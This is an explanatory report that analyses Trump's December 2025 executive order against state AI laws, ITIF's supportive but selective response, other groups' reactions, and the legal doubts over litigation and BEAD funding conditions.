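# ITIF's reaction to Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

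## What did the executive order tell federal agencies to do?

On 11 December 2025, US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it he told federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in court, withhold some federal money from states that have such laws, and draft a national law for Congress. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, responded the next day through its Center for Data Innovation. ITIF called the order justified and federal preemption essential, but said that executive action alone could not settle the matter.

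### Preemption and the reach of an executive order

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), preemption can be express or implied. It is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly bars state law, and implied when courts infer the bar from a statute's structure and purpose. Courts may find that federal rules fill a whole field, such as nuclear safety, and leave states no room to add to them. They may also find a conflict, either because nobody could obey both sets of rules or because the state rule obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. Congress can choose to set only a minimum standard, which leaves stricter state laws in force. This is called floor preemption.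 The Supreme Court treats Congress's purpose as the "ultimate touchstone" in every preemption case. It sometimes starts by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, mostly to the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that it can have the force of law only if the President issues it under one of the powers granted to the office. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), by Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, says Trump's order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The order directs officials to work on lawsuits, grant conditions and agency proceedings that might weaken those laws later. Every state AI law already in force therefore remained in force immediately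 after the order. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn advised businesses to plan to keep complying with state laws.

### Two failed attempts in Congress

Trump issued the order after states had passed AI laws but Congress had not. Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, about 100 of which became law, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. All 50 states introduced at least one, according to Governing. These totals are a poor guide to the burden on AI companies because many of the measures are narrow, such as limits on the use of AI in mental health care. Colorado had passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found that no state passed anything similarly broad in 2025.

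Republicans in Congress first tried to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, through a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The House passed it, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Blackburn had just abandoned a deal on a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

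The dispute over the moratorium was partly about money, because its sponsors had tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), through which the federal government pays states to extend internet access. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which sets out Cantwell's side, says the provision forced states to choose between enforcing AI protections and accepting BEAD money. Bullock reads the final drafts more narrowly, as endangering BEAD money only for states that chose to take a share of an extra $500 million.

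Supporters of preemption tried again in November with the annual defense bill. On 18 November Trump complained on social media of "overregulation by the States", and the next day the administration circulated a six-page draft executive order, according to *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025). On 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated his remark as a second defeat for the technology companies behind the idea. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

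### From the leaked draft to the signed text

The November draft and the signed order both have nine sections and give agencies nearly the same instructions. The news outlet Transformer published the draft in full, and a transcription is available as *Rumored Trump EO*. The draft had a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Samantha Lattof, a researcher for Colorado's legislature, notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the White House still uses this title in the web address of the signed order, and that some news reports use it too.

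The statement of purpose changed most. In the draft, the White House attacked a California law, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to write and publish safety protocols. It called the law "complex and burdensome" and said it was based on a "purely speculative" worry about catastrophic risk. It also blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt by companies to turn regulation to their advantage. None of this is in the signed order, in which Trump singles out only Colorado's law. Bullock thought the deletion lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

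The signed order added conciliatory language. Trump now proposed to act "with the Congress" and wanted a national framework that would protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. The draft had told the Justice Department to challenge "State AI laws" without qualification, but a small edit limited this to laws inconsistent with federal policy.

### The instructions and their deadlines

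The executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes it US policy to seek "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Sections 3 to 8 assign the work of carrying out that policy.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
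| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies onerous state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a policy notice on BEAD money | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
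| 7 | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on deceptive AI outputs | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Prepare a legislative recommendation | None |

Section 3 calls for an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It can challenge a law for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, for being preempted by existing federal regulations, or for being "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The first argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits state laws which discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. The Task Force may challenge laws on the Commerce Department's list but does not have to wait for that list. The Justice Department created the Task Force on 9 January 2026, and the Washington Legal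 Foundation (2026) found that no other agency met its deadline.

Section 4 requires Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and to say which it would refer to the Task Force. The order doesn't define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems) to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce may also name state laws that promote innovation, an option that wasn't in the draft.

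Until Commerce publishes this list, no state can lose BEAD money under section 5(a), and the FCC's 90-day period does not start. If Commerce had published the list on the last day allowed, the FCC would have had until 9 June 2026.

**Federal money (section 5).** Congress created the BEAD broadband program in 2021 with $42.45 billion. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the program, restructured it and withdrew approval for all spending except on building networks. The leftover money, known as non-deployment funds, will probably exceed $21 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). States wanted to keep this money, and its future was already in dispute before Trump tied it to AI. Section 5(a) tells Commerce to issue a notice making states with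 onerous AI laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order does not threaten money for building networks. The notice must also explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband, which would give the White House the link it needs between the two subjects.

Section 5(b) is vaguer and potentially larger in scope. It requires every agency to review its discretionary grants, where the agency has some choice over who gets the money, and decide whether it may attach a condition to them. Under that condition, a state without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already has one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. Bullock estimates that federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year and that more than a quarter of this is discretionary,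 though he expects most of those discretionary grants to be unaffected. Agencies must also consult David Sacks, who was Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto at the time. The White House added this requirement after the leak.

**Disclosure (section 6).** The chair of the FCC, which regulates communications, must open a proceeding on whether the agency should adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump did not order the FCC to adopt one. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) that the order does not specify which companies the standard would cover or what they would have to report.

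The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 7 of the order requires the agency's chair to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. DLA Piper reads this to mean that a state cannot require a company to give consumers untruthful results if federal law forbids the company to deceive them.

**A national law (section 8).** Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, must draft a proposal for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. They may not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. A fourth exclusion covers "other topics as shall be determined". Bullock points out that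 these exclusions apply only to section 8. The order's text does not bar the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

### A worked example: Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 AI law shows how the parts of the order work together. The law had not yet been repealed in December 2025. The state legislature repealed and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported.

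Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas like jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. If an employer in Denver uses software to rank job applicants, for example, both the employer and the software's developer must use "reasonable care" to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. The employer must generally run a risk management program, assess the system's impact every year, and tell applicants about the system before using it to decide on them. A rejected applicant gets the reasons and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. If either company discovers that the system has discriminated, it must notify the state attorney general within 90 days.

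Commerce could put Colorado's law on its list under either of the mandatory headings. Trump had already argued for the first, writing that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. If software ranks applicants from one group lower on average and the developer adjusts it to close the gap, then on the White House's theory the first ranking was truthful and the adjusted one is false. However, the statute's definition covers only "unlawful differential treatment or impact", and the order leaves out the word "unlawful". For the second heading, Commerce could cite the notices to applicants and the reports to the attorney general as compelled disclosure. Colorado could reply that the act disclaims any obligation that would infringe First Amendment rights.

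After listing the law, Commerce could refer it to the Task Force. The act applies to anyone "doing business in this state" who develops such a system, including a company based in California, so the Justice Department could argue that Colorado was regulating interstate commerce. Colorado would also become ineligible for its non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allowed. Another agency might offer the state a grant on condition that it did not enforce the act. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so if Colorado accepted, nobody could make the Denver employer comply while the grant ran.

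The FCC's standard might displace some of the paperwork that Colorado's law requires, such as the technical documentation a developer must give to an employer, but it is less clear whether a standard "for AI models" would cover the employer's own notices to applicants. The FTC's statement would bear more directly on the law's central duty to prevent discrimination, because companies and federal lawyers could cite it to argue that this duty requires companies to deceive. States would have good counterarguments in court. The legislative recommendation would be the most direct route, because an act of Congress could displace Colorado's law outright, and none of the three named exclusions covers a law about private hiring and lending.

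## What did ITIF say about the order, and what did it leave out?

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 as a nonprofit, nonpartisan research institute. On its website, ITIF says it has "a considered faith in markets and businesses of all sizes" and argues that public policy should almost always favor innovation over limits on it. Its Center for Data Innovation works on data and AI policy. Daniel Castro founded and directs the center, and by November 2026 he was also ITIF's president, according to ITIF's *Daniel Castro*.

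Companies, foundations and individuals fund ITIF. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. In mid-2026 the list included Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, along with broadband companies such as AT&T and Comcast and many firms in other industries. AI companies would have fewer rules to follow if federal law displaced state AI laws. The list omits the amounts given, and ITIF says it keeps its editorial independence. The list is evidence of a shared interest, but it can't establish that donors influenced what ITIF said about the order.

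ITIF's *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* (2025) is a five-paragraph statement by Castro that the center issued on 12 December. In October 2023, the center had also welcomed President Joe Biden's AI order, which Trump's order describes as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### Fragmentation and pressure on Congress

Castro began by arguing that the United States could not win the AI race without a coherent national framework, and that state laws would keep dividing the American market until Congress acted. In that situation, he thought it "both prudent and justified for the administration to step in". He called federal preemption "essential" because states had proposed "conflicting rules on a general-purpose technology that depends on national scale".

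Castro didn't name any conflicting rules, but a colleague had listed some of the bills that worried the center five months earlier. Lee (2025), in *Without a Federal Moratorium, US AI Policy Will Fragment Further*, objected to three:

- New York's RAISE Act would make developers of the most advanced models keep detailed documentation, commission outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million.
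- An Illinois bill would make businesses with ten or more employees publish yearly reports on how their "high-impact" AI systems meet five principles, including fairness and contestability.
- California's SB 420 would require impact assessments before companies release high-risk automated decision systems.

As Lee describes them, a company could obey all three at once, so they are better evidence of duplicated work than of conflict. Lee also wrote that a startup "must now adhere to dozens of state frameworks", but many of the AI laws states passed in 2025 were narrow.

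Castro wrote that the order "raises the cost of federal inaction" and added, "That pressure is intentional—and overdue." He did not explain how the pressure would reach Congress. The direct costs fall on states, which may have to defend lawsuits or give up grants. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that deterrence was at least part of the aim, because lawsuits take months or years and a state has to consider that expense even if it expects to win. If he is right, the order could slow state lawmaking without getting Congress to act. It could also weaken the case for a national law, since fewer state laws would mean less of the patchwork that Castro wanted Congress to fix.

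### How far the exclusions reach

Castro also praised the order for drawing "sensible boundaries". He wrote that "carving out areas such as child safety and state procurement" leaves states "clear lanes" for policies that affect only their own operations or residents. In *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws*, published in May 2025, he had similarly asked Congress to displace broad state rules on how companies build and use AI, but accepted that states had their own concerns in areas such as public education, local government and election communications.

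The order's exclusions are narrower than Castro described. As Bullock noted, section 8(b) limits only the legislative recommendation. The Justice Department could still sue over a state law requiring chatbot companies to protect minors, and Commerce could still list the law as onerous, which could cost the state its non-deployment funds.

White House officials gave the impression that the order would leave child safety laws alone. At the signing, David Sacks said of "kids safety" that "we're not pushing back on that" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). Conner quotes an earlier social media post in which Sacks promised that preemption would not affect child safety or force communities to host data centers. On child safety, however, the promise covered only "generally applicable state laws", which might not include a law written specifically for AI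 chatbots. Conner notes that the White House could easily have written such limits on preemption into the sections on lawsuits and grants. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns for child protection, reads the text the same way in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*

The best argument for Castro's reading comes from an opponent of the order, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford. In *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, Pfefferkorn (2025) accepts that the exclusions nominally cover only the recommendation, but she expects officials to respect them when carrying out the rest of the order too. Her main example is state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These laws mostly punish people who make or share the material, so they hardly burden AI companies, and suing to overturn them would be politically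 disastrous. Dozens of states have them, and the government doesn't have the staff to challenge every AI law, so officials need some subjects they can skip.

Pfefferkorn extends her prediction to chatbots. The order opposes state laws that require models to alter their "truthful outputs". A law that stopped chatbots from giving minors accurate information about suicide methods would technically do that, but she doubts that the administration would challenge it. Her reasons make restraint likely, but a state couldn't rely on them if officials changed their minds, and section 9 says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

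The exclusions also don't follow Castro's principle. He described a role for state laws with purely local effects, but the exclusions in section 8(b) depend on a law's subject. A child safety law can qualify for an exclusion even if it binds chatbot companies across the country, while Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination doesn't qualify even when it protects a Denver job applicant from a Denver employer.

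### The review of state laws

Castro called the order "measured" because it calls for evaluating state laws "on their merits". He thought this would help separate proposals that "genuinely threaten innovation" from those that "may offer useful insights". He was right that the order does not treat every state law as equally bad, since Commerce has to choose which ones to list and which to refer to the Justice Department.

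But section 4 is lopsided. Commerce "shall" identify onerous laws and "may additionally identify" laws that promote innovation, so it doesn't have to name any of the latter. A state gains nothing under the order from a favorable listing but can lose broadband money because of an unfavorable one. Commerce must assess whether a law conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, but it doesn't have to consider how well the law protects people or whether its benefits outweigh its costs. The evaluation also covers only "existing" laws, whereas Castro wrote of "proposals".

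Castro's last claim was that executive action is meant to "catalyze—not replace—congressional leadership". The order supports this well. Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress", and he presented the measures against state laws as necessary "[u]ntil such a national standard exists". Section 8 calls for a legislative recommendation, which Castro welcomed in March 2026 in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*.

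However, the order set no deadline for that recommendation, though it set one for most of the other tasks. Several of those tasks could limit state laws without a vote in Congress. A court could strike down a law at the Task Force's request, the FCC could adopt a standard that preempts state rules, or a state could agree not to enforce its law in return for a grant. If these measures succeeded, they would replace part of what Castro wanted Congress to do.

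### The Task Force, BEAD and legal authority

Castro's statement covered the evaluation, the exclusions and the recommendation to Congress, but it did not mention that the order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. He left out the AI Litigation Task Force, BEAD, the FCC and the FTC. He also did not discuss what legal authority the administration had to act against state laws. He came closest when he conceded that "executive action alone cannot resolve the issue", but he didn't say whether the obstacle was legal or political.

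Three weeks before the order, ITIF wrote about BEAD on a different question. Its *Letter to NTIA Assistant Secretary Roth on Closing the Digital Divide* (2025) asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to let states use leftover BEAD money to make home internet affordable for poor households. ITIF cited survey data in which 15 percent of unconnected households named cost as the main reason and only 3 percent named a lack of available service. It estimated that about $20 billion would pay for this help for an average of six years.

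Two months after the order, ITIF's *Comments to NTIA Regarding Permissible Use of BEAD Nondeployment Funds* (2026) opposed suggestions that NTIA take the leftover BEAD money back from the states, calling this "contrary to the letter of the law". ITIF argued that Congress provided the money as grants to states for listed purposes, which NTIA "may expand but not contract". The comments mentioned AI only as a possible use of the money, and ITIF opposed that use because AI companies can afford to build their own infrastructure.

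ITIF did not apply this argument to the order's condition on state AI laws. Taking money back from every state does differ from making some states ineligible. But a state that lost its share over an AI law would have no leftover BEAD money for the affordability program that ITIF wanted, so the order put two of ITIF's goals in conflict.

ITIF returned to preemption in June 2026, after reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to combine it with bills on children's online safety and digital replicas. In *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026), Ash Johnson, a senior policy manager at ITIF, asked Congress to pass preemption separately. She did not mention the Task Force or BEAD either. These documents don't show whether ITIF approved of the lawsuits and funding conditions or preferred to keep attention on Congress.

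### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025, seven months before the order, the center supported a much stronger measure, the ten-year moratorium, when a House committee took it up. Hodan Omaar, a senior policy manager at the center, wrote in a statement titled *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, "The most powerful AI policy Congress could enact right now is restraint". She argued that a temporary halt would give Congress room to set a national direction "before the patchwork becomes permanent". After the Senate removed the moratorium, Castro urged Congress to bring it back as a separate bill in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025).

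From May to December, Omaar and Castro both held that different rules in different states raise costs and weaken the United States against foreign rivals, and both wanted Congress to resolve the issue. The moratorium would have been an act of Congress that stopped states from enforcing their laws, while the order did not stop any state from doing anything on the day Trump signed it.

ITIF's argument about time also changed. Omaar wanted to give Congress more time to deliberate, but by December Castro welcomed pressure on Congress to act faster. These positions are compatible if Congress had wasted its chance in between, which is roughly how Castro saw it.

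What the center wanted from national policy also shifted. Omaar preferred to rely on existing laws and avoid "a premature rush into unnecessary new rules". Castro said in December that the country needed a "national regulatory framework", though he still wanted regulation to be "targeted and minimally invasive". On the states, Omaar wrote that fifty separate AI regimes were "fragmentation at its worst" and did not mention any area that states should keep. Castro's praise for "clear lanes" was more generous, but he had already left local matters to the states in a May 2025 essay, so the center had not reversed its position.

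### Other supporters of the order

Like ITIF, three other supporters of the order that favor light regulation said Congress still had to act. All three told their readers about the Task Force. They were R Street, a free-market think tank, in *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*; Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, in *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*; and Taxpayers Protection Alliance, the most critical of the three, in *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025).

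| Group | AI Litigation Task Force | Conditions on federal money | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro (ITIF) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Should lead, with the order as a catalyst |
| R Street | Supported | Described without objection | "must step up" |
| Consumer Choice Center | Described, in a statement welcoming the order | Not mentioned | "must finish the job" |
| Taxpayers Protection Alliance | Supported, with a warning about its legal arguments | Opposed | "must move toward a federal AI framework" |

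James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center explained more explicitly than Castro why the order could not be enough. He wrote that executive orders can steer agencies and set enforcement priorities but cannot create a stable, long-term framework, and he called this one "a bridge".

R Street described the exclusions more accurately than Castro did, presenting them as limits on what the White House would ask Congress to preempt. It also worried that federal agencies might use the order to expand their power over AI "without clear statutory authorization from Congress". A group that wants less regulation would gain little if new federal rules replaced state ones.

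Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance called the Task Force a "laudable goal" if it targeted only state laws that were already unlawful. He urged the administration not to stretch the dormant Commerce Clause to attack state laws that are constitutional unless Congress says otherwise. He also feared that letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are "truthful" could threaten free speech. He objected most sharply to the funding conditions, which he called "a worrisome weaponization of federal grants" that could do lasting damage to federalism.

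## Can the executive branch override state AI laws without Congress?

The day after Trump signed the order, Pat Garofalo, director of state and local policy at the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, objected that it "can't wipe out enacted state laws". His statement, *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), called the order an attempt to "intimidate and blackmail states through litigation and funding threats".

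His legal point is correct, but the White House had not claimed otherwise. Its plan relies on existing law: the Constitution's Commerce Clause, the 2021 statute behind BEAD, and the statutes that govern the FCC and the FTC. ITIF discussed none of these in its statement. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that preemption ordinarily requires an act of Congress, or at least congressional authorization, and that the executive branch cannot provide either on its own.

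### Lawsuits under the dormant Commerce Clause

Courts infer the dormant Commerce Clause from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, and they apply it even where Congress has passed no law. The Justice Department therefore needs no new statute to argue in court that a state AI law violates the doctrine, but a judge decides whether it does. Before Trump signed the order, a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, pointed out that the department could bring some of these suits without it.

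The best-known version of the argument against state AI laws comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, find three limits in the case law. A state may not discriminate against outside businesses to help its own, burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify, or regulate conduct wholly outside its borders. They accept that few AI bills explicitly discriminate, so they rely on the other two limits.

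The burden test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona wanted cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there too, which would have protected its growers' reputation. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona, holding that a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is valid unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that test harder to meet. The Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, though most of the farmers affected were in other states. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate line of pigs for California, or stop selling there, and higher compliance costs alone did not make the law unconstitutional. Perault and Ramaswamy stress that six of the nine justices still wanted to keep the *Pike* test. Four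 of them, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed with the pork producers about the law's burden on interstate commerce, citing a price increase of 9.2 percent and effects on farmers who might never sell in California.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack the choices pork farmers had. New York's RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". If a Texas company released a model that anyone could download, and another business built a New York service on it, the Texas company could be liable even if it had no customers there. Its license could ban use in New York, but users could easily get around the ban. The company would have no separate New York version to sell and no practical way to leave the market. Perault and Ramaswamy add that startups have few lawyers, and that mandatory assessments of catastrophic harm could divert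 staff from more routine safety problems.

Adam Thierer of R Street repeated the burden argument to a House subcommittee. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he wrote that courts have been clear that a state law may be unconstitutional if its interstate costs substantially outweigh its local benefits. His source was Perault and Ramaswamy's essay, so his testimony adds little independent legal support. He also told Congress not to wait for the courts. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* makes a similarly modest claim, that AI regulation "may in some cases" violate the doctrine or the First Amendment.

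Bullock thinks the state laws most often named as targets would probably survive. He reads *Ross* as generally requiring purposeful discrimination against outside businesses, and says that supporters of the burden argument tend to cite the dissenters and ignore the majority. He doesn't think *Pike* helps them much. The Court noted in *Pike* that it was not dealing with a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety regulation. A judge who accepted Andreessen Horowitz's argument would have to find that the RAISE Act would do little for safety, although New York's legislature concluded the opposite. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". Bullock does expect a court to strike down a law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones.

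The challengers have a better argument on geographic reach. In June 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a Minnesota law on generic drug prices because it controlled transactions outside the state, according to *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), filed by the Association for Accessible Medicines, which had challenged the law. But in *Cookware Sustainability Alliance v. Kessler*, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed a similar challenge to the state's ban on cookware containing certain long-lasting chemicals. The drug law set prices for sales between companies elsewhere, while the cookware law governed what people could sell in Minnesota. Most state AI laws look more like the cookware law, since they apply when somebody offers or uses a system in the state.

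The Harvard essay adds a technical reason to expect states to win. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because websites then had no good way to tell which visitors were in New York. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law and acknowledged how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, but the essay infers from it that companies can now locate users and adjust a service state by state. That reasoning works for a chatbot on a company's own servers but is weaker for the Texas company above, which loses control of its model once people download it. Downloadable models are probably the challengers' best test case, although the RAISE Act applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which few startups build.

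Challengers would also struggle to prove their case. Ramaswamy and Perault concede in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh costs against benefits well. Because the challenger has to show that the burden is excessive, missing data will usually help the state.

The order gives the Task Force two other grounds for challenging state laws. The first is that existing federal regulations already preempt a state law. Bullock doubts that this will work against many of the targeted laws, because there are few federal AI regulations for them to conflict with. He also notes that companies could have brought such cases themselves, and in December 2025 he knew of none against the most prominent state laws. The second ground, that a law is "otherwise unlawful", could cover free speech claims. Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports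 that in August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's existing lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools. The judge let the law stand for the time being without deciding the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

### Whether the BEAD statute allows an AI condition

*The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026), the most detailed analysis of the broadband money, concludes that the states have the better reading of the statute. Brian McGrail, a lawyer who previously advised the deputy secretary of commerce, leads policy work at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with risks from AI.

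Congress gave BEAD a formula that fixes each state's share according to how many of its homes and businesses lack broadband. The state then submits a plan, and NTIA decides whether "the use of funds proposed" is "in the public interest", serves the purposes of the act and falls within a list of permitted uses. If a state doesn't use its whole share, NTIA must redistribute the rest to other states under the same formula.

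The administration's theory relies on the words "public interest" and "purposes". AI applications need fast networks, so a state law that held back AI could reduce demand for the networks BEAD funds. NTIA could then treat the state's AI policy as relevant when approving the spending plan. The list of permitted uses also ends with a catch-all for anything NTIA considers necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program".

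McGrail replies that the public interest test applies to the proposed use of the money, and a state's AI law is not a use of the money. NTIA can reject a plan to buy the wrong equipment at too high a price. If it could also deny a state its share because of an unrelated law, Congress's formula would mean little. ITIF made a related point in February 2026, arguing that NTIA could not take the leftover money back from states. McGrail reads the catch-all in light of the items before it, which concern connections, mapping, devices and the like. He also sees no natural limit to the demand theory, since cryptocurrency runs on fast networks too and NTIA could use the same reasoning to punish states that regulate it.

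Even if a judge found the wording ambiguous, McGrail thinks three rules of interpretation would favor the states:

- Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over matters of "vast economic and political significance".
- Congress must state the conditions on a federal grant unambiguously, so that states know what they are accepting.
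- Congress must be "unmistakably clear" when it displaces traditional state powers, such as consumer protection.

The BEAD statute doesn't mention AI, which makes all three rules hard to satisfy. The administration could answer that courts have mostly applied the major questions doctrine to regulations, not grants, as McGrail acknowledges. That objection doesn't apply to the other two rules, which concern states.

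### Limits on court review

The administration's best protection may be procedural. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies for acting arbitrarily. It also required disputes over those decisions to go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. That court must uphold NTIA unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, so a state could lose even if it has the better reading of the statute.

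States would have to argue that an action beyond NTIA's powers is not a decision "under" the statute, so the restriction doesn't apply. Bullock and McGrail consider this argument plausible but difficult, and McGrail notes that the Supreme Court described this kind of claim as narrow in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). He adds that courts are reluctant to read such restrictions as blocking constitutional claims.

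Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, was more cautious than McGrail about the states' chances. In Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025), he said the statute gives the head of NTIA a lot of leeway and that a challenge on statutory grounds could be difficult. He saw more room for constitutional objections, especially over whether an AI condition is related closely enough to broadband.

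A ruling on transportation grants shows how states might win and why BEAD conditions are harder to challenge. The Department of Transportation had required grant recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island held that the requirement exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. States couldn't easily argue that NTIA's conditions are arbitrary, because of the exemption. They could make that argument against most other agencies that added AI conditions to discretionary grants under section 5(b). Bullock expects the outcomes to depend on the wording of each statute, since Congress gave some agencies so much discretion that they may be able to withhold a grant for almost any reason.

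### The spending power and the West Virginia example

The Spending Clause lets Congress attach conditions to federal money, within five limits that the Supreme Court set out in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). McGrail expects the administration to satisfy three of them.

| Requirement | McGrail's assessment |
|---|---|
| The spending serves the general welfare | Probably satisfied |
| States get clear notice of the condition | Depends on whether the BEAD statute authorizes it |
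| The condition relates to the program's purpose | Close, but likely to follow the ruling on the statute |
| The condition breaks no other constitutional rule | Probably satisfied, depending on NTIA's notice |
| The pressure does not amount to compulsion | Probably satisfied |

The main precedent on the last requirement is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had threatened to withhold all Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the program. The Court found this coercive because more than 10 percent of a state's overall budget was at stake.

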